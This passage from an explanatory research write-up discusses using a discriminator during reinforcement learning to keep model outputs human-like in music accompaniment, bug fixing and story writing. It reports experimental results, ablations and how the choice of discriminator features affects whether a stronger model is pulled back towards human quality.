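| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The songs themselves | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without hurting harmony. The gain in variety was consistent across three training runs, with a mean of 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, and standard deviations of at most 1.5. On songs from a collection not used in training, variety rose from 8.0 to 11.3, close to the songs' own 11.0.

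Wu and colleagues also had 12 experienced musicians play with three systems. On average, the musicians rated the new system highest on every question, and significantly higher than an earlier reinforcement learning system on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the earlier system had also been trained on only one of the three song collections and without a bonus for randomness, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

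Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 without increasing variety. Letting it read the melody as well as the chords lowered harmony to 0.467 and variety to 23.5. The researchers suspect this happened because the discriminator memorised training pairs. Hiding the melody also prevents the discriminator from penalising the policy for matching chords to the melody better than the songs do, because it can't compare the two.

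### Choosing which human traits to keep

The function $\phi$ determines what the policy can learn from people. A useful way to choose its features is to ask what should happen if the model departs from human work in either direction.

| Human trait | If the model has less of it | If the model has more of it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mix of tones and plots | worse | probably worse | show it to the discriminator |
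| Unnecessary edits to code | better | worse | measure it and penalise only the excess |
| Typing slips, plot holes | better | worse | hide it from the discriminator |
| A favourite opening phrase | no matter | no matter | hide it from the discriminator |

A discriminator suits only traits for which the human frequency is the right target, because it pushes the policy towards that frequency whether the policy shows the trait too often or too rarely. PreciseCoder's precision score avoids this for edits. A repair that fixes every bug with fewer lines than the reference still gets full marks, whereas a discriminator could classify it as model-written and lower its reward.

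VARL uses broader features than this test would allow. For bug fixing, the discriminator reads the whole program, so it can learn people's naming habits and leftover clutter as well as the size of their edits. For stories, the prompt for Gemini's descriptions also covers plot holes, character depth and originality, so the discriminator could penalise a model whose plots became more consistent than those on Reddit.

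Removing a single feature can matter a lot, as Wiliński and colleagues found when they left length out of PARED. But hiding a quality doesn't help if the discriminator can infer it from a visible trait. For example, a visible edit size could reveal the quality of a repair if the best repairs often need a larger rewrite.

The researchers chose the features in these experiments, but the people who will use the answers know better which traits they value. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing the source of each repair. In 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with less excess editing easier to review. They also agreed strongly with one another, which makes edit size a fairly safe trait to preserve. Literary quality is a harder case because trained writers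 and the public wanted different things from the same excerpts.

A simple instruction is also worth trying before any training. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit across 50 model settings fell by a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. Damani and colleagues' experience suggests that further training on unit tests can override such a request.

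### When the model is better in a way the discriminator can see

The gate protects an improvement only if the verifier can detect it. Suppose the verifier in the three-answer example passes both the middling answer and the best one, which make up 26% and 74% of the policy's passing answers. An ideal discriminator then scores the middling answer 0.70 and the best one 0.21, so training moves the policy towards the middling answer. The two scores become equal when the best answer makes up 25% of the policy's output. Mean quality is then 0.775, which is above the human mean of 0.70 because the bad answers are gone, but well below the policy's original 0.895.

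If the features don't distinguish the two passing answers, both get the same score. Training then only removes the bad answer, and if the other two keep their old proportions, mean quality rises to 0.92. So whether the same demonstrations help or harm this policy depends on the choice of features.

None of the experiments tested a model whose output was already better than the human data. GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story in 78% of comparisons after VARL training, and 35% of the bug fixes failed their tests. The accompaniment model's harmony was far worse than that of the songs. So the discriminators were pulling each policy towards human work that was still better on the main measure of quality.

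Training can also be unstable while the human data is still better. Damani and colleagues updated their discriminator only when its accuracy fell below 80%, and Wu and colleagues paused its updates whenever the policy's average reward for realism was too low. Both groups wanted to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from.

A direct test would start from a model whose stories people already prefer to the Reddit stories in blind comparisons. Researchers could train one copy with the full description prompt and another with the questions about coherence, depth and originality removed. If the first copy's win rate fell and the second's held steady, this would show that the choice of features can protect a model's lead.
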